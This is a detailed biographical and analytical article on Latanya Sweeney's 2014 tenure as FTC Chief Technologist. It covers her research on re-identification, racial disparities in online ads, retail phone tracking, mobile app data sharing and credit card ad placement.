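# Latanya Sweeney as Chief Technologist of the Federal Trade Commission

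## The FTC, the post of Chief Technologist and Sweeney's earlier research

Latanya Sweeney is an American computer scientist at Harvard University who works on data privacy and on discrimination by automated systems. In 2014 she was Chief Technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The Chief Technologist advises the agency's chair, who was then Edith Ramirez, on technology. On her web page, *Latanya Sweeney, Ph.D*, Sweeney gives Chief Technology Officer as another name for the post. Her work at the agency included a public demonstration of phone tracking in shops, a blog, a summer research fellowship and a study of which websites received which credit card advertisements.

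Ramirez announced the appointment in November 2013, and Sweeney started in January 2014. She came from Harvard, where she was a professor of government and technology and had founded the Data Privacy Lab. She had also testified before Congress and the European Commission.

The date of her departure is less certain. An archived FTC staff biography, *Lorrie Faith Cranor*, lists earlier chief technologists and gives Sweeney's term as January to September 2014. The Hill's *New FTC chief technologist worked on Snowden docs* said she left "after a year", which would mean about December. The FTC's list is the stronger source because it comes from the agency and gives months rather than a round figure. But it also dates the start of her successor, Ashkan Soltani, to September 2014, and his appointment became public only on October 21, the date of the tweet reproduced in Engadget's *FTC appoints privacy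 consultant as its new Chief Technologist* (2014). He was due to join in November, according to the Benton Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist*. If the list is wrong about his arrival, it may be a month or two off on her departure as well. The best estimate of her term is about nine months.

### What the FTC can do

The FTC's broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception and unfairness are separate tests. The FTC explains both in *Big Data* (2016), a report on how existing law applies to the statistical use of consumer data.

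A practice is deceptive if a company says something, or leaves something out, that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters. The FTC charged CompuCredit, a credit card marketer, with deception for promoting its card for cash advances without telling customers that taking one, paying for marriage counselling or shopping at a pawn shop would lower their credit limit.

A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if nobody lied. In its case against the data broker ChoicePoint, the FTC alleged that the company had sold personal information on more than 163,000 people to identity thieves posing as ordinary subscribers, despite obvious warning signs.

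Section 5 applies to most companies, with exceptions that include banks, federal credit unions and airlines. It does not list protected groups. In 2016 the FTC suggested that the section might apply to a firm that sells data products to customers who use them to discriminate. The FTC also helps enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which, unlike Section 5, directly forbids discrimination in lending on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. Other agencies, including the Department of Justice and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also enforce ECOA.

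A violation is usually proved by showing disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it refuses single people or charges them more than married people, even if its data show that single people repay less often. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group. For example, where ethnic groups live in different postal codes, a lender that decides by postal code may harm one group much more than others without ever asking about race. The lender can defend the rule by showing a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory rule would have met the same need.

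The FTC has used both theories. It has pursued lenders that allegedly ignored public assistance income, which is disparate treatment. It also settled with two mortgage lenders whose loan officers had allegedly charged minority applicants more than non-Latino white applicants, by margins that credit risk could not explain.

A third statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers companies that sell reports on people for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing. These companies must take reasonable steps to keep the reports accurate, and they must let people see and correct them.

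### An advisory post

Sweeney held none of these powers. The commissioners decide whether the FTC brings a case, and the Chief Technologist advises them. The FTC announced that Sweeney would advise it "on evolving technology and policy issues", the same words it had used for both of her predecessors. That advice could still involve cases. The FTC reported that when Jon Leibowitz, Ramirez's predecessor as chair, created the post, he told the press that he expected the first holder to contribute to coming privacy enforcement. But Sweeney's presence at the agency in 2014 is not enough to credit her with a settlement it reached that year.

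The first Chief Technologist was Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, who served from January 2011 to August 2012. Steve Bellovin of Columbia University, a specialist in network security, followed from September 2012 to August 2013. Both were professors on loan from their universities. In *I'm Going to Washington*, Bellovin (2012) wrote before he started that he would be back at Columbia in a year. The post was then vacant for about four months until Sweeney arrived. A term of one to two years allows for a study or two and some persuasion, but an investigation can easily last longer.

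### Re-identification

Sweeney became known for re-identification, which means linking records stripped of names back to the people they describe. In 1997 she identified the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a set of records that had no names but gave each patient's birth date, sex and postal code. She did this by matching the records to a public voter list, which gave the same three details next to each voter's name.

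The trick works because the combination is far rarer than any of its parts. In a postal area of 10,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2, or about 58,000, possible combinations of birth date and sex. If the dates fall at random, about 84 percent of residents will have a combination that nobody else in the area shares. Sweeney estimated that the figure for the US population was 87 percent. A match is strong evidence but not quite proof, because somebody missing from the voter list could share all three details.

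Her best-known theoretical work, on a standard called k-anonymity, addresses this weakness. A data release meets the standard if every record in it shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If k is five, anyone who tries to match a voter to the medical file finds at least five records that fit and cannot tell which is right.

### The 2013 study of online advertisements

Her other line of research was newer. It began before she joined the FTC, when a search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, but its database held no arrest record for her. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral advertisements from the same company, although it held arrest records under all three names.

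In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies, nearly all from earlier research on birth records and hiring. She then looked online for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. She checked the assumption about race against photographs where she could find them. Black people appeared in 88 percent of the pictures for Black-associated names, and white people appeared in 96 percent of those for white-associated names. In September and October 2012 she searched for every full name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's stored data between searches so one would not influence the next.

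The four companies that placed the most advertisements on Reuters.com all sold public records, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". The main comparison therefore covers only that company's advertisements. For Google.com, Sweeney also counted wording about criminal records as suggesting an arrest.

| Website | First names associated with | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
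|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black people | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White people | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black people | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google.com | White people | 66 | 53 | 80% |

A gap as large as the one on Reuters.com would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, and one as large as that on Google.com less than once in a hundred. Sweeney also applied a test from employment law, which treats a hiring practice as suspect if one group's rate of success is below 80 percent of another's. With a neutral advertisement counted as a success, the ratio was 77 percent on Reuters.com and 40 percent on Google.com. Employment law does not govern advertisements, so these figures measure the size of the gap but do not establish a violation.

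The percentages for Google.com don't show how much more often Instant Checkmate's advertisements appeared there for Black-associated names. About 44 appeared for every 100 such names searched, compared with 5 for every 100 white-associated names. Nearly all the advertisements shown for Black-associated names hinted at a criminal past.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Some individual names broke the pattern. "Dustin", a white-associated name, drew arrest wording in 81 percent of its Instant Checkmate advertisements on Reuters.com, while "Imani", a Black-associated name, drew it in only 25 percent. Sweeney reported that the pattern also held within subsets of the sample. Among names she found through professional qualifications, the gap was wide, at 63 percent for Black-associated names and 47 percent for white-associated ones. Among names from a people-search site, the figures were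 57 and 51 percent, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in seven. Her tests also treat each advertisement as independent. If advertisements for the same first name tended to have similar wording, her figures understate the uncertainty. The overall gap on Reuters.com is large enough that I would still expect it to be statistically significant.

The study could not show why the advertisements differed, and Sweeney left that question open. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an advertisement for the same search. Google at first showed them equally often, then shifted towards whichever version drew the most clicks. Instant Checkmate may have supplied arrest wording more often for Black-associated names. Or it may have supplied the same wording for all names, and the public clicked on the arrest version more often when the name sounded Black, which led Google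 to show that version more. Sweeney also raised the possibility that Google's method of storing advertisements for quick delivery favored some versions, and she allowed for a mixture of causes. Instant Checkmate's founders told her in December 2012 that they assigned wording by groups of last names and not by first names. That would point towards the clicks, but she had only their word for it. Settling the question would take Google's click records and Instant Checkmate's instructions to Google, since counting advertisements from the outside cannot identify the cause.

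The distinction matters for the law described above because a company that chose its wording by race would be treating people differently on purpose, while a system that learned the pattern from clicks looks more like a neutral rule with an unequal result.

In the spring of 2014, while Sweeney was in office, the FTC did act against Instant Checkmate, but on different grounds, and the company paid $550,000 in civil penalties. According to the FTC, the company had promoted its records for screening employees and tenants without complying with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly through advertisements shown to people searching for background checks on nannies and housekeepers. The agency's summary mentions neither race nor Sweeney, and there is no good reason to credit her with the case.

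### The reasons for the appointment

In the FTC's announcement, Ramirez praised Sweeney's "groundbreaking work in the anonymization of sensitive consumer information and privacy technology". The accompanying summary of Sweeney's research listed the removal of identifying details from data, privacy technology and the protection of health information. The announcement did not mention discrimination or give the advertising study as a reason for hiring her. Ramirez may still have had the study in mind, since it was less than a year old and well known in the field. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Latanya Sweeney and Andrea Matwyshyn to Join FTC*, published the same day, described both the Weld case and the advertising research.

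Sweeney's reputation as a privacy researcher lasted through her term. When Soltani's appointment became public in October 2014, MediaPost's *FTC Taps Privacy Researcher Soltani For Chief Technologist Role* still introduced her as the researcher who had cast doubt on anonymization. Yet her time at the FTC became known largely for a different kind of work, the study of credit card advertisements that she presented in September 2014. Her Harvard Kennedy School profile, *Latanya Sweeney*, now credits her with launching the field of algorithmic fairness as well as pioneering data privacy. In a profile for Wellesley College's Albright Institute, also titled *Latanya Sweeney*, she recalls that one of her goals at the agency was to make it easier for other people to work on problems where technology and policy meet.

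## Phone tracking, the blog and the research fellowship, January to August 2014

Sweeney's first public work at the FTC was a post on Tech@FTC, the blog where the agency's chief technologists wrote in their own names. She wanted the blog to involve outside thinkers in the FTC's problems, according to the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Latanya Sweeney's new blog "Tech@FTC"*. Sweeney (2014) warned in "My phone at your service", posted on February 12, 2014, that anyone can set up sensors to record the signals a phone sends out and learn where it has been. Some shops were already trying this on their customers.

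A week later, FTC staff held a public seminar on the practice, and Sweeney showed visitors how it worked. The agenda, the FTC's *Mobile Device Tracking* (2014), scheduled her demonstration in the hallway outside the conference center for 25 minutes before the seminar and again afterwards. A press photograph in Kerr's *Stores can see where you go by tracking your phone* (2014) shows her pointing to phone data on a screen. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, spoke at the seminar and told E-Commerce Times, in *Smartphone Tracking*, that the event had shown how easily anyone with a laptop could collect such data.

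### How a shop follows a phone

A phone with its Wi-Fi on looks for networks by sending short messages called probe requests. Each one contains the phone's MAC address, a 48-bit number that identifies its network hardware. In 2014 this number normally stayed the same for the life of the phone. Phones send probes even when not connected to a network, so a shop can pick them up from customers who never join its Wi-Fi.

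A sensor records the address, the time and the strength of the signal. One sensor can show that a phone was in the shop and how long it stayed. With several, a company can compare signal strengths to estimate the phone's position, because the signal is usually strongest at the nearest sensor. A series of these estimates for one address traces the phone's path through the shop. If the company keeps its records, it can also tell new visitors from returning ones. If it works for several chains, it can follow a phone from one chain to another.

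The owner cannot tell that this is happening because the sensor picks up the phone's signals without sending any back. A shop can put up a sign, but radio signals pass through walls, so the sensors may also pick up people next door or on the pavement who never see it. Ashkan Soltani, who gave the seminar's technical overview and later succeeded Sweeney, made this point on the FTC blog in April 2015. He also explained how a MAC address, which contains no name, can be linked to one. People who sign in to a commercial hotspot may give their names, and some probes list networks the phone has used before, which can include those at the owner's home or workplace.

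### Whether hashing makes the records anonymous

The tracking companies said their data were anonymous because they hashed each address before storing it. Hashing runs the address through a mathematical function that turns it into a random-looking string. Several of the larger companies had agreed to a code of conduct that called for hashing, signs in shops and a website where people could opt out. One of them, Euclid, said no third party could recover the address from the string.

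But the same address always produces the same string. The companies relied on this to recognize returning phones, but it also means that the string can be used to track a phone just as the address could. In Web Policy's *Questionable Crypto in Retail Analytics* (2014), the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer gave the example of someone who knows that Alice visited one shop on Tuesday morning and another on Thursday afternoon. That person can look for a string that appears in both places at those times, then look up where else Alice's phone has been. Sweeney had found Governor Weld's medical record in much the same way.

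The original address is also easy to recover. Nobody knows how to reverse a good hash function, but an attacker can hash every possible address until one produces the same string. Ed Felten, the first Chief Technologist, had described this attack on the FTC blog in 2012, using Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, and he wrote that a laptop could try them all in less time than it takes to fetch a coffee.

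Reversing a hashed MAC address requires trying at most about 321 billion of the 281 trillion addresses that 48 bits allow. The first half of each address is a manufacturer's code, and manufacturers had been assigned only 19,130 codes. Each code leaves 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, addresses, for a total of 19,130 × 2²⁴. Mayer thought consumer hardware could compute roughly a billion hashes a second. At that rate, trying every address takes about five minutes. He tested the method on his own phone's address with a rented server, which took 12 minutes and cost 65 cents.

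A company can make guessing harder by mixing a secret value into the calculation. Felten accepted that this works as long as the value stays secret. Mayer objected that an employee or intruder who can get the strings can probably get the secret value too. Soltani later suggested changing the value over time or from shop to shop. This would protect shoppers better by breaking the link between visits, but retailers would lose some of their figures on repeat customers. The companies' hashing kept that link, and their claim of anonymity was wrong.

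### The dispute over tracking

Retailers wanted the data to improve store layouts, shorten lines and compete with online shops. They also hoped to catch thieves, according to ZwillGen's *Are You Tracking Customers In Your Stores?* (2014). Mallory Duncan of the National Retail Federation told the seminar that "one could just as easily substitute the word 'observing'" for tracking. In his view, a shop learned no more from following phones than it could from watching its customers. The comparison is fair for a checkout line but poor for a record of someone's visits over many months, which no sales assistant could compile by watching.

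The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, took about the same position. In its *Comments after February 2014 Workshop on Mobile Device Tracking* (2014), CDT accepted default tracking by shops for short-term analysis, provided that people could opt out and the shop removed identifying details after each visit. For records covering several visits or shops, CDT wanted companies to ask permission first. Schoen wanted to change the phones themselves. In an EFF announcement before the seminar, he called tracking an unintended consequence of technologies like Wi-Fi that "should be viewed as a security problem and fixed", and he later suggested that phones should change their MAC addresses frequently.

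The department store chain Nordstrom had already tried phone tracking in 17 of its shops, starting in September 2012, with signs at the doors. Kerr reported that it stopped in May 2013 after some customers complained.

Sweeney discussed the harm in a June 2014 NPR interview (WFAE transcript, *How Retailers Use Smartphones To Track Shoppers In The Store*). She gave the hypothetical example of a divorce case in which one side used such records to ask whether a spouse had been near a particular phone. She said that airplane mode stops the probes, but that they start again if the owner turns Wi-Fi back on. Some apps could also change the phone's MAC address. The industry's opt-out website was little better, since people had to find that address and type it in, and sensors still picked up the phone before the company discarded the data.

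Sweeney had been looking for an option between accepting the tracking and switching off the phone. In a May 2 post in *Technology Science*, Sweeney (2014) summarized three of her ideas. Shops could offer an app that rewarded customers who agreed to tracking, or run a local Wi-Fi network that gave no internet access but sent offers to people who joined it. Phones could also let their owners control the probes. CDT credited her with a related proposal, that phones should wait for networks to announce themselves instead of constantly sending out their own addresses.

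The last of these seems best to me, because it protects people who have never heard of tracking. The rewards app would at least ask for consent, but CDT's general objection to loyalty programs also applies to it: discounts put a price on privacy, and people with less money are less able to refuse them.

### The Nomi case and changing addresses

An FTC attorney, Amanda Koulousias, said at the time that the seminar was meant to inform the agency and a staff report. It was not a step towards new rules. In April 2015 the FTC brought a case against the tracking company Nomi Technologies, but on the narrower ground of deception. Nomi had collected data on about nine million devices between January and September 2013. The charge depended on promises Nomi had made. According to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, Nomi promised in its privacy policy that people could opt out in the shops and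 would learn there that tracking was in use. In fact they could opt out only on Nomi's website.

The commissioners split over the case. The majority wrote that hashing "can easily be 'reversed'" and cited Mayer's experiment. Sweeney had left by then, the conduct predated her arrival, and there is no good evidence that she contributed to the case.

Changes to phones have done more to limit this kind of tracking. In June 2014 Apple announced that its next operating system, iOS 8, would use random MAC addresses while searching for Wi-Fi. Early versions were patchy, partly because a phone could still reveal its real address when it joined a network. Current iPhones and Android phones generally use random addresses when searching and, by default, a different one for each network they join. A shop using the 2014 method would now struggle to recognize most phones on a second visit. Schoen's proposal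 was closer to this solution than Sweeney's, but I know of no evidence that either influenced Apple.

In July 2024, after the technique had fallen out of use, FTC staff again warned companies that hashed identifiers are not anonymous, citing Nomi as one example.

### The other seminars and the data broker report

The phone-tracking seminar was the first of three that FTC staff organized that spring. The second, on March 19, dealt with scores that companies use to predict how consumers will behave. The FTC said, in a passage quoted by App Developer Magazine, that these scores could affect which offers people received and whether they reached a senior customer service agent. Sweeney had no known part in this second seminar.

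She did speak at the third, on health data, on May 7. The agenda, the FTC's *Consumer Generated and Controlled Health Data* (2014), lists a 15-minute talk by her on where health records go after a patient is treated. Much of the material came from her research at Harvard, where her team had used public records requests to find out who shared health data with whom. In a summary of her talk posted on Twitter, the FTC (2014) reported that 33 states sold or shared personal health data and that only three of them adhered to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Her slides, which the FTC published, also described an experiment in which she matched 43 percent of a set of news stories about patients to records in a Washington State health database. The stories contained the kind of detail that an employer, creditor or neighbor might already know and could have used to find the same records.

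In the next talk, Jared Ho, an attorney in the FTC's Mobile Technology Unit, presented a staff test of health and fitness apps. Health Data Management's *FTC Concerned with Health Data Sharing Apps* reported that twelve apps had sent information to 76 third parties. In the slides, Ho described these results as preliminary observations by FTC staff.

Later in May the Commission published a report on data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers. The Commission and its staff produced the report largely from information that the FTC had demanded from nine brokers in December 2012, more than a year before Sweeney took office.

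### Technology science

Sweeney opened her May 2 blog post by taking sole responsibility for it and saying that it did not necessarily reflect the views of the FTC or any commissioner. She said much the same on NPR. Her suggestions for shops were therefore not FTC policy. Neither was her March 6 post about Apple billing parents for purchases their children had made in apps, although the Commission had announced a settlement with Apple on that subject in January.

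"Technology Science" was the most ambitious of these posts. Sweeney argued that new products often clash with law or custom because nobody deals with the problem until the design is finished, and society then has to accept the product as it is or reject it. Her first example was Sony's 1983 camcorder, which recorded sound and had no mute button, though adding one would have cost a fraction of a penny. Some states restrict the recording of conversations without consent, so people who filmed in public could break wiretapping laws without meaning to.

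Another example resembled the phone-tracking problem. In 1999 Intel planned to give each computer processor a permanent number that websites could read. Privacy and consumer groups complained to the FTC, and Intel had abandoned the plan by April 2000. Yet mobile phones later carried their own permanent number, the MAC address, and shops had begun to use it. Her example of a success was SSL, the encryption that Netscape built into its web browser in the 1990s. It let people send credit card numbers to online shops without exposing them to eavesdroppers.

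She thought the existing remedies were too weak. Companies could consider privacy from the start of a design but might have no reason to. A camcorder maker that had studied the risk might have concluded, correctly, that any conflict was years away and would cost it nothing. Chief privacy officers work for their companies, and university courses on technology and policy tend to leave engineers and lawyers with their separate methods. Sweeney proposed a new discipline, technology science, that would use experiments and surveys to find such conflicts early and work out alternatives. An agency like the FTC could not have ordered Sony to add a mute button, but with such research it could have advised the company and warned the public.

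The point about incentives is convincing. Her claim that social science might have forecast the public's reaction is weaker, and one of her own examples counts against it. After police in Tampa used facial recognition to scan the crowd at the 2001 Super Bowl, several cities and legislatures considered restrictions. The September 11 attacks reversed the trend, and no survey taken that spring could have predicted that.

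### The summer fellowship

The post ended by advertising a program that put some of these ideas into practice, which Sweeney had announced by email on April 15. *FTC Summer Research Fellowship Program* (Sweeney, 2014) described ten weeks of paid, full-time work at the agency from June 16. Students would gain experience in research relevant to the FTC and help the agency understand new technology. Applicants did not have to be programmers, but they had to be US citizens enrolled at a college or university, with at least two years of undergraduate study completed and an interest in government, technology or computer science.

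Sweeney listed four fellows in her slides from that September: Krysta Dummit, James Graves, Paul Lisker and Jinyan Zang. Dummit had studied chemistry at Princeton, with a certificate in computer science. Graves had a law degree and long experience in data security, and was working on a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Lisker was a computer science student at Harvard, and Zang had a Harvard degree in economics. They worked with Sweeney on the study of online advertisements that she presented in September and on an investigation of mobile apps.

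Zang, Dummit and colleagues published the results in October 2015 as *Who Knows What About Me?* in *Technology Science*, a Harvard journal named after the discipline Sweeney had proposed. According to a note at the end of the paper, they carried out the work at the FTC in the summer of 2014 under the fellowship program, and the conclusions are their own. Sweeney was both an author of the paper and the journal's editor-in-chief, but she took no part in reviewing it.

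In June and July 2014, the team tested 110 popular free apps, 55 on an Android phone and 55 on an iPhone. They used each app for 10 to 20 minutes, created accounts, entered personal details and agreed to every permission request except, in general, those for push notifications. The phones reached the internet through a computer that recorded and decrypted their web traffic. The researchers then searched the recordings for the details they had entered and for the phone's location, and checked possible matches by eye. FTC staff had used a similar method in their test of health apps.

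| Data sent to a third party | Android apps | iPhone apps |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 73% | 16% |
| Name | 49% | 18% |
| Location | 33% | 47% |

On average, an Android app sent potentially sensitive data to 3.1 third-party domains and an iPhone app to 2.6. Apps shared medical information less often. Of the 30 medical and fitness apps, 3 passed on medical search terms or similar entries, and one of these, Drugs.com, sent words such as "herpes" to five outside domains. Both systems required an app to get permission before reading a user's location, but not before sharing what the user had typed into it. Zang and colleagues suggested that app stores should show more prominently which third parties receive such data.

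The comparison between the two phones is less reliable. The researchers could not switch off all of the operating systems' background activity, so some traffic to Google and Apple may have had nothing to do with the app under test. These two companies were also among the most common recipients. On Android, personal details went mostly to Google's domains, so the 73 percent figure for email addresses may be too high. Background activity also affected an obscure domain, safemovedm.com, which received connections during tests of 51 of the 55 Android apps. These connections continued when no app was running, and the researchers left them out of their results. The search also could not detect data that an app had hashed or sent outside ordinary web traffic, which would have made the totals too low.

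## The September 2014 study of credit card advertisements

Sweeney and Jinyan Zang, one of the summer fellows, presented the credit card study on September 15, 2014, at the FTC workshop "Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?"

Sweeney began with the Pittsburgh Courier, once the most widely circulated Black newspaper in the country. In 1911 its staff reviewed each advertisement before running it, to avoid insulting or alienating readers. By 2014 an ad network filled the ad space on the Courier's website, and no one at the paper reviewed the ads. In their slides, *If the appropriateness of an advertisement for a publication ...* (2014), Sweeney and Zang asked how well an automated system would judge which ads suit a particular publication.

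An ad network such as Google's takes bids from advertisers. Each bid contains the text of the ad, keywords for the audience the advertiser wants, and the price the advertiser will pay for a showing or a click. When somebody opens a web page, the network compares the bids with the page and picks an ad before the page finishes loading. Google was delivering more than 30 billion ads a day this way. Sweeney and Zang could not see how the network chose ads, so they studied the results.

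### The data

The study used ad records from MixRank, a company that constantly scans the web and notes which ads appear on which sites. Its archive excludes behavioral targeting, in which a network chooses an ad based on what it knows about the individual visitor. Any differences in the archive should therefore come from the sites, not their visitors.

To separate good cards from bad ones, Sweeney and Zang searched Google in August 2014 for articles on the best and worst credit cards. They used the top results to list 25 praised cards and 25 criticized cards. A card needed to be mentioned in only one article to be listed.

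The lists give a rough idea of a card's quality but don't reliably show what kind of customer it is meant for. The praised list includes Capital One's secured card, which people with weak credit can get by putting down a deposit, while the criticized list includes Visa Black, a luxury card. The praised list also appears to count one American Express card twice, under two versions of its name.

Two other companies supplied information about the websites. Alexa ranked them by traffic. Comscore had recorded the browsing of 46,000 American households across about four million sites in 2013. It also had data on each household's race, income, age, education and size, and on whether it included children.

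### The Omega Psi Phi website

The study grew out of a website that Omega Psi Phi, a fraternity popular among Black college men, had set up for its hundredth anniversary in 2011. MixRank's archive showed ads there for graduate degrees and luxury vacations, which suited the audience. It also showed a flashing Instant Checkmate ad inviting visitors to view their own arrest record, an ad for a criminal lawyer, and ads for credit cards. Two of the cards, First Premier and Centennial, were on the criticized list, and none were on the praised list.

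It is hard to imagine the Courier's staff of 1911 approving the arrest ad for such readers. But this case cannot show how common the problem was. Sweeney and Zang turned to credit cards because of what they had seen on this site, so the site is not an independent test of the idea they got from it. The ad for one of the two cards, called Centennial, may also have an innocent explanation, since ad networks match keywords and the site was celebrating a centennial.

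### Popularity of the sites

Sweeney and Zang first asked whether popular websites got more ads for praised cards. They found that those ads were concentrated on sites in the middle of the popularity range. Ads for criticized cards appeared at every level of popularity, with more on less popular sites.

The exact ranks are doubtful. In both the FTC's final transcript of the workshop and its video transcript, Sweeney says that the largest number of ads for criticized cards appeared on sites ranked "above a billion" and that most ads for praised cards appeared on sites ranked between 100,000 and one billion. The slides give no figures. But fewer than 300 million domain names were registered at the time, so no site could have ranked above a billion. "A million" would make more sense in both places.

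There are also far more obscure websites than popular ones, so even randomly placed ads would become more numerous further down the ranking. But ads for praised cards did not follow the same curve. This could be because the issuers of criticized cards bid low and won mainly where few others were bidding, or because the issuers of praised cards chose to avoid obscure sites.

### Exclusive audiences

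The second approach looked at who visited each site. Sweeney and Zang adapted a measure that the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had used to identify distinctively Black first names. For a given site and group:

exclusivity index = percentage of the group that visits the site ÷ sum of the percentages for all comparable groups

Suppose 30 percent of Black households visit a shop's website, and 10 percent each of white, Latino and Asian households do. The index for Black households is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. If all four groups were equally likely to visit, it would be 0.25.

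A site can score high for a group that makes up only a minority of its audience. If there are five times as many white households as Black ones, white visitors to this site still outnumber Black visitors by five to three. Zang made the same point about Footlocker.com, which scored high for Black households but had many other visitors.

According to slides from a later workshop, published by the FTC (2014), Sweeney and Zang first kept only the sites that at least 10 percent of some group had visited, which reduced the number from about four million to 15,615. They then called a site exclusive to a group if its index was more than two standard deviations above the average for that group. This left 5,756 sites.

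| Group | Number of exclusive sites | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | indiatimes.com, youku.com |
| Black | 22 | worldstarhiphop.com, footlocker.com |
| Latino | 5 | univision.com, musica.com |
| White | 5 | legacy.com, cabelas.com |
| Income over $100,000 | 83 | nytimes.com, forbes.com |
| Income under $15,000 | 50 | king.com, zynga.com |
| Aged 65 or over | 45 | whitepages.com, instantcheckmate.com |

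The 5,756 sites are 37 percent of the popular ones, a large share for a cutoff meant to identify exceptions. The share is probably this large because Sweeney and Zang compared groups by six household characteristics and by combinations of them, which gave each site dozens of chances to meet the cutoff. The cutoff is a reasonable way to find sites worth examining, but it is not a test of statistical significance.

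Sites with exclusive audiences turned up at almost every level of popularity, so an advertiser could easily reach one unintentionally. Ads for praised cards from Capital One, Citibank and Discover appeared on sites exclusive to Asian households, including dealstobuy.com and visajourney.com, so the results did not simply show good cards going to white people and bad cards to everyone else. Discover's ads reached households with incomes over $100,000 through the investment site seekingalpha.com, but they also reached 18- to 20-year-olds. Ads for Capital One's secured card appeared on sites exclusive to people aged 25 to 29 and to those over 65.

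The speakers asked in their slides whether sites with ads for criticized cards had more uniform audiences, but they did not answer this in the talk. Their examples of card ads on exclusive sites were all for praised cards. Neither speaker compared how often praised and criticized cards appeared on sites with mostly Black or Latino audiences, so the talk could not establish a racial disparity.

### Content of the sites

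The third approach was to test whether a site's content could predict the ads it received. The speakers illustrated the idea in their slides with a sample "for demonstration purposes", but reported no results from it. The closest evidence was a comparison of the most common ad for American Express's Blue card with the most common ad for First Premier.

Zang said the American Express sites, which included Harvard Magazine and Yale's alumni magazine, had a clear theme of higher education. He saw no such theme for First Premier, whose sites included Omega Psi Phi's and ones about G.I. Joe toys, the singer James Taylor and the Civil War.

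The lists of sample sites on the slides suggest a less dramatic contrast. American Express ads also appeared on pellgrantinformation.com, which is named after a federal grant for students in financial need, and on several sites about nursing schools. Six of the 24 sites listed for First Premier had "card" or "credit" in their names, including easycreditcardapproval.net. An ad network that matches keywords would place credit card ads on those six sites regardless of the visitors' race.

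### Causes and press coverage

Even a clear racial pattern would not have established its cause, just as it had not in the 2013 study. Advertisers' choices or the public's clicks could again have produced it, and rival advertisers might also have outbid one issuer but not another. MixRank's archive recorded where ads appeared but not the bids for them, and Sweeney and Zang had no data on who clicked, applied or got which card. Sweeney concluded cautiously that too few ads of one kind, or too many of another, "could lead to a disparate impact".

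Vice went further on whether the consumer profiles used for targeting were proxies for race and income. It called the research preliminary but reported that the work "suggests that this is exactly the case". The study could not have tested this, because MixRank's data excluded ads chosen by visitors' profiles. Vice also reported that better cards were concentrated on sites, such as Harvard Magazine's, with higher-income visitors. The Pell grant site is one reason to doubt that this was generally true.

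Sweeney had promised a blog post with more details and then a paper. Her post, *Online ads roll the dice*, appeared on Tech@FTC on September 25, 2014. The paper was probably never published, and without it nobody can check how many ads the study covered or how large the differences were.

### Whether ad placement can break the law

Sweeney ended the talk with three questions for the legal panel that followed. If an ad network puts a harmful ad on a publisher's site, what are the publisher's rights and responsibilities? What circumstances are necessary and sufficient for a community like Omega Psi Phi's to suffer an adverse impact? Since a network could check a site's exclusivity in the fraction of a second it takes to choose an ad, should it have to run that check or provide an equivalent remedy?

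An FTC moderator, Patrick Eagan-Van Meter, asked the panel more narrowly whether it would break any law to market cards with high interest and low credit limits on certain websites because of who visited them.

Leonard Chanin, a former head of regulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), thought generally not, at least for credit unrelated to housing. He assumed that anyone could apply for the better card by another route. If the better terms were available only through the targeted ads, consumers might suffer a real injury. Regulators might also ask questions if a lender's records showed that different groups had ended up with very different cards. Sweeney and Zang had no such records, so on Chanin's view their evidence was not enough to raise legal questions.

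Chanin also warned that if ECOA, the law against discrimination in lending, applied to all marketing, a women's shoe shop that offered its own credit could not advertise that credit only to women, because that would treat men differently. Berin Szoka of the think tank TechFreedom told AdExchanger, in *FTC Big Data Workshop*, that extending discrimination law to marketing was "crazy" and would harm consumers.

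Lee Peeler, who ran the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, considered how Section 5 would apply. To show that an ad was unfair, the FTC would have to consider how easily the people who saw it could find a better product elsewhere. Unfairness would be hard to show for credit card ads because anyone online can compare cards in minutes, though people who do not know they qualify for a better card may never look.

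Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech who had just written a paper on fair marketing, thought the law had "some teeth". His main example was a CFPB case from June 2014. GE Capital had offered some customers a way to reduce their debts, but not those who preferred to communicate in Spanish or had addresses in Puerto Rico. It agreed to provide $169 million in remedies. Swire also quoted CFPB guidance that creditors may not advertise in ways that tend to encourage some borrowers and discourage others on a prohibited basis. He thought regulators might examine a lender whose own data showed a disparity, since online marketers often have good estimates of their audience's demographics.

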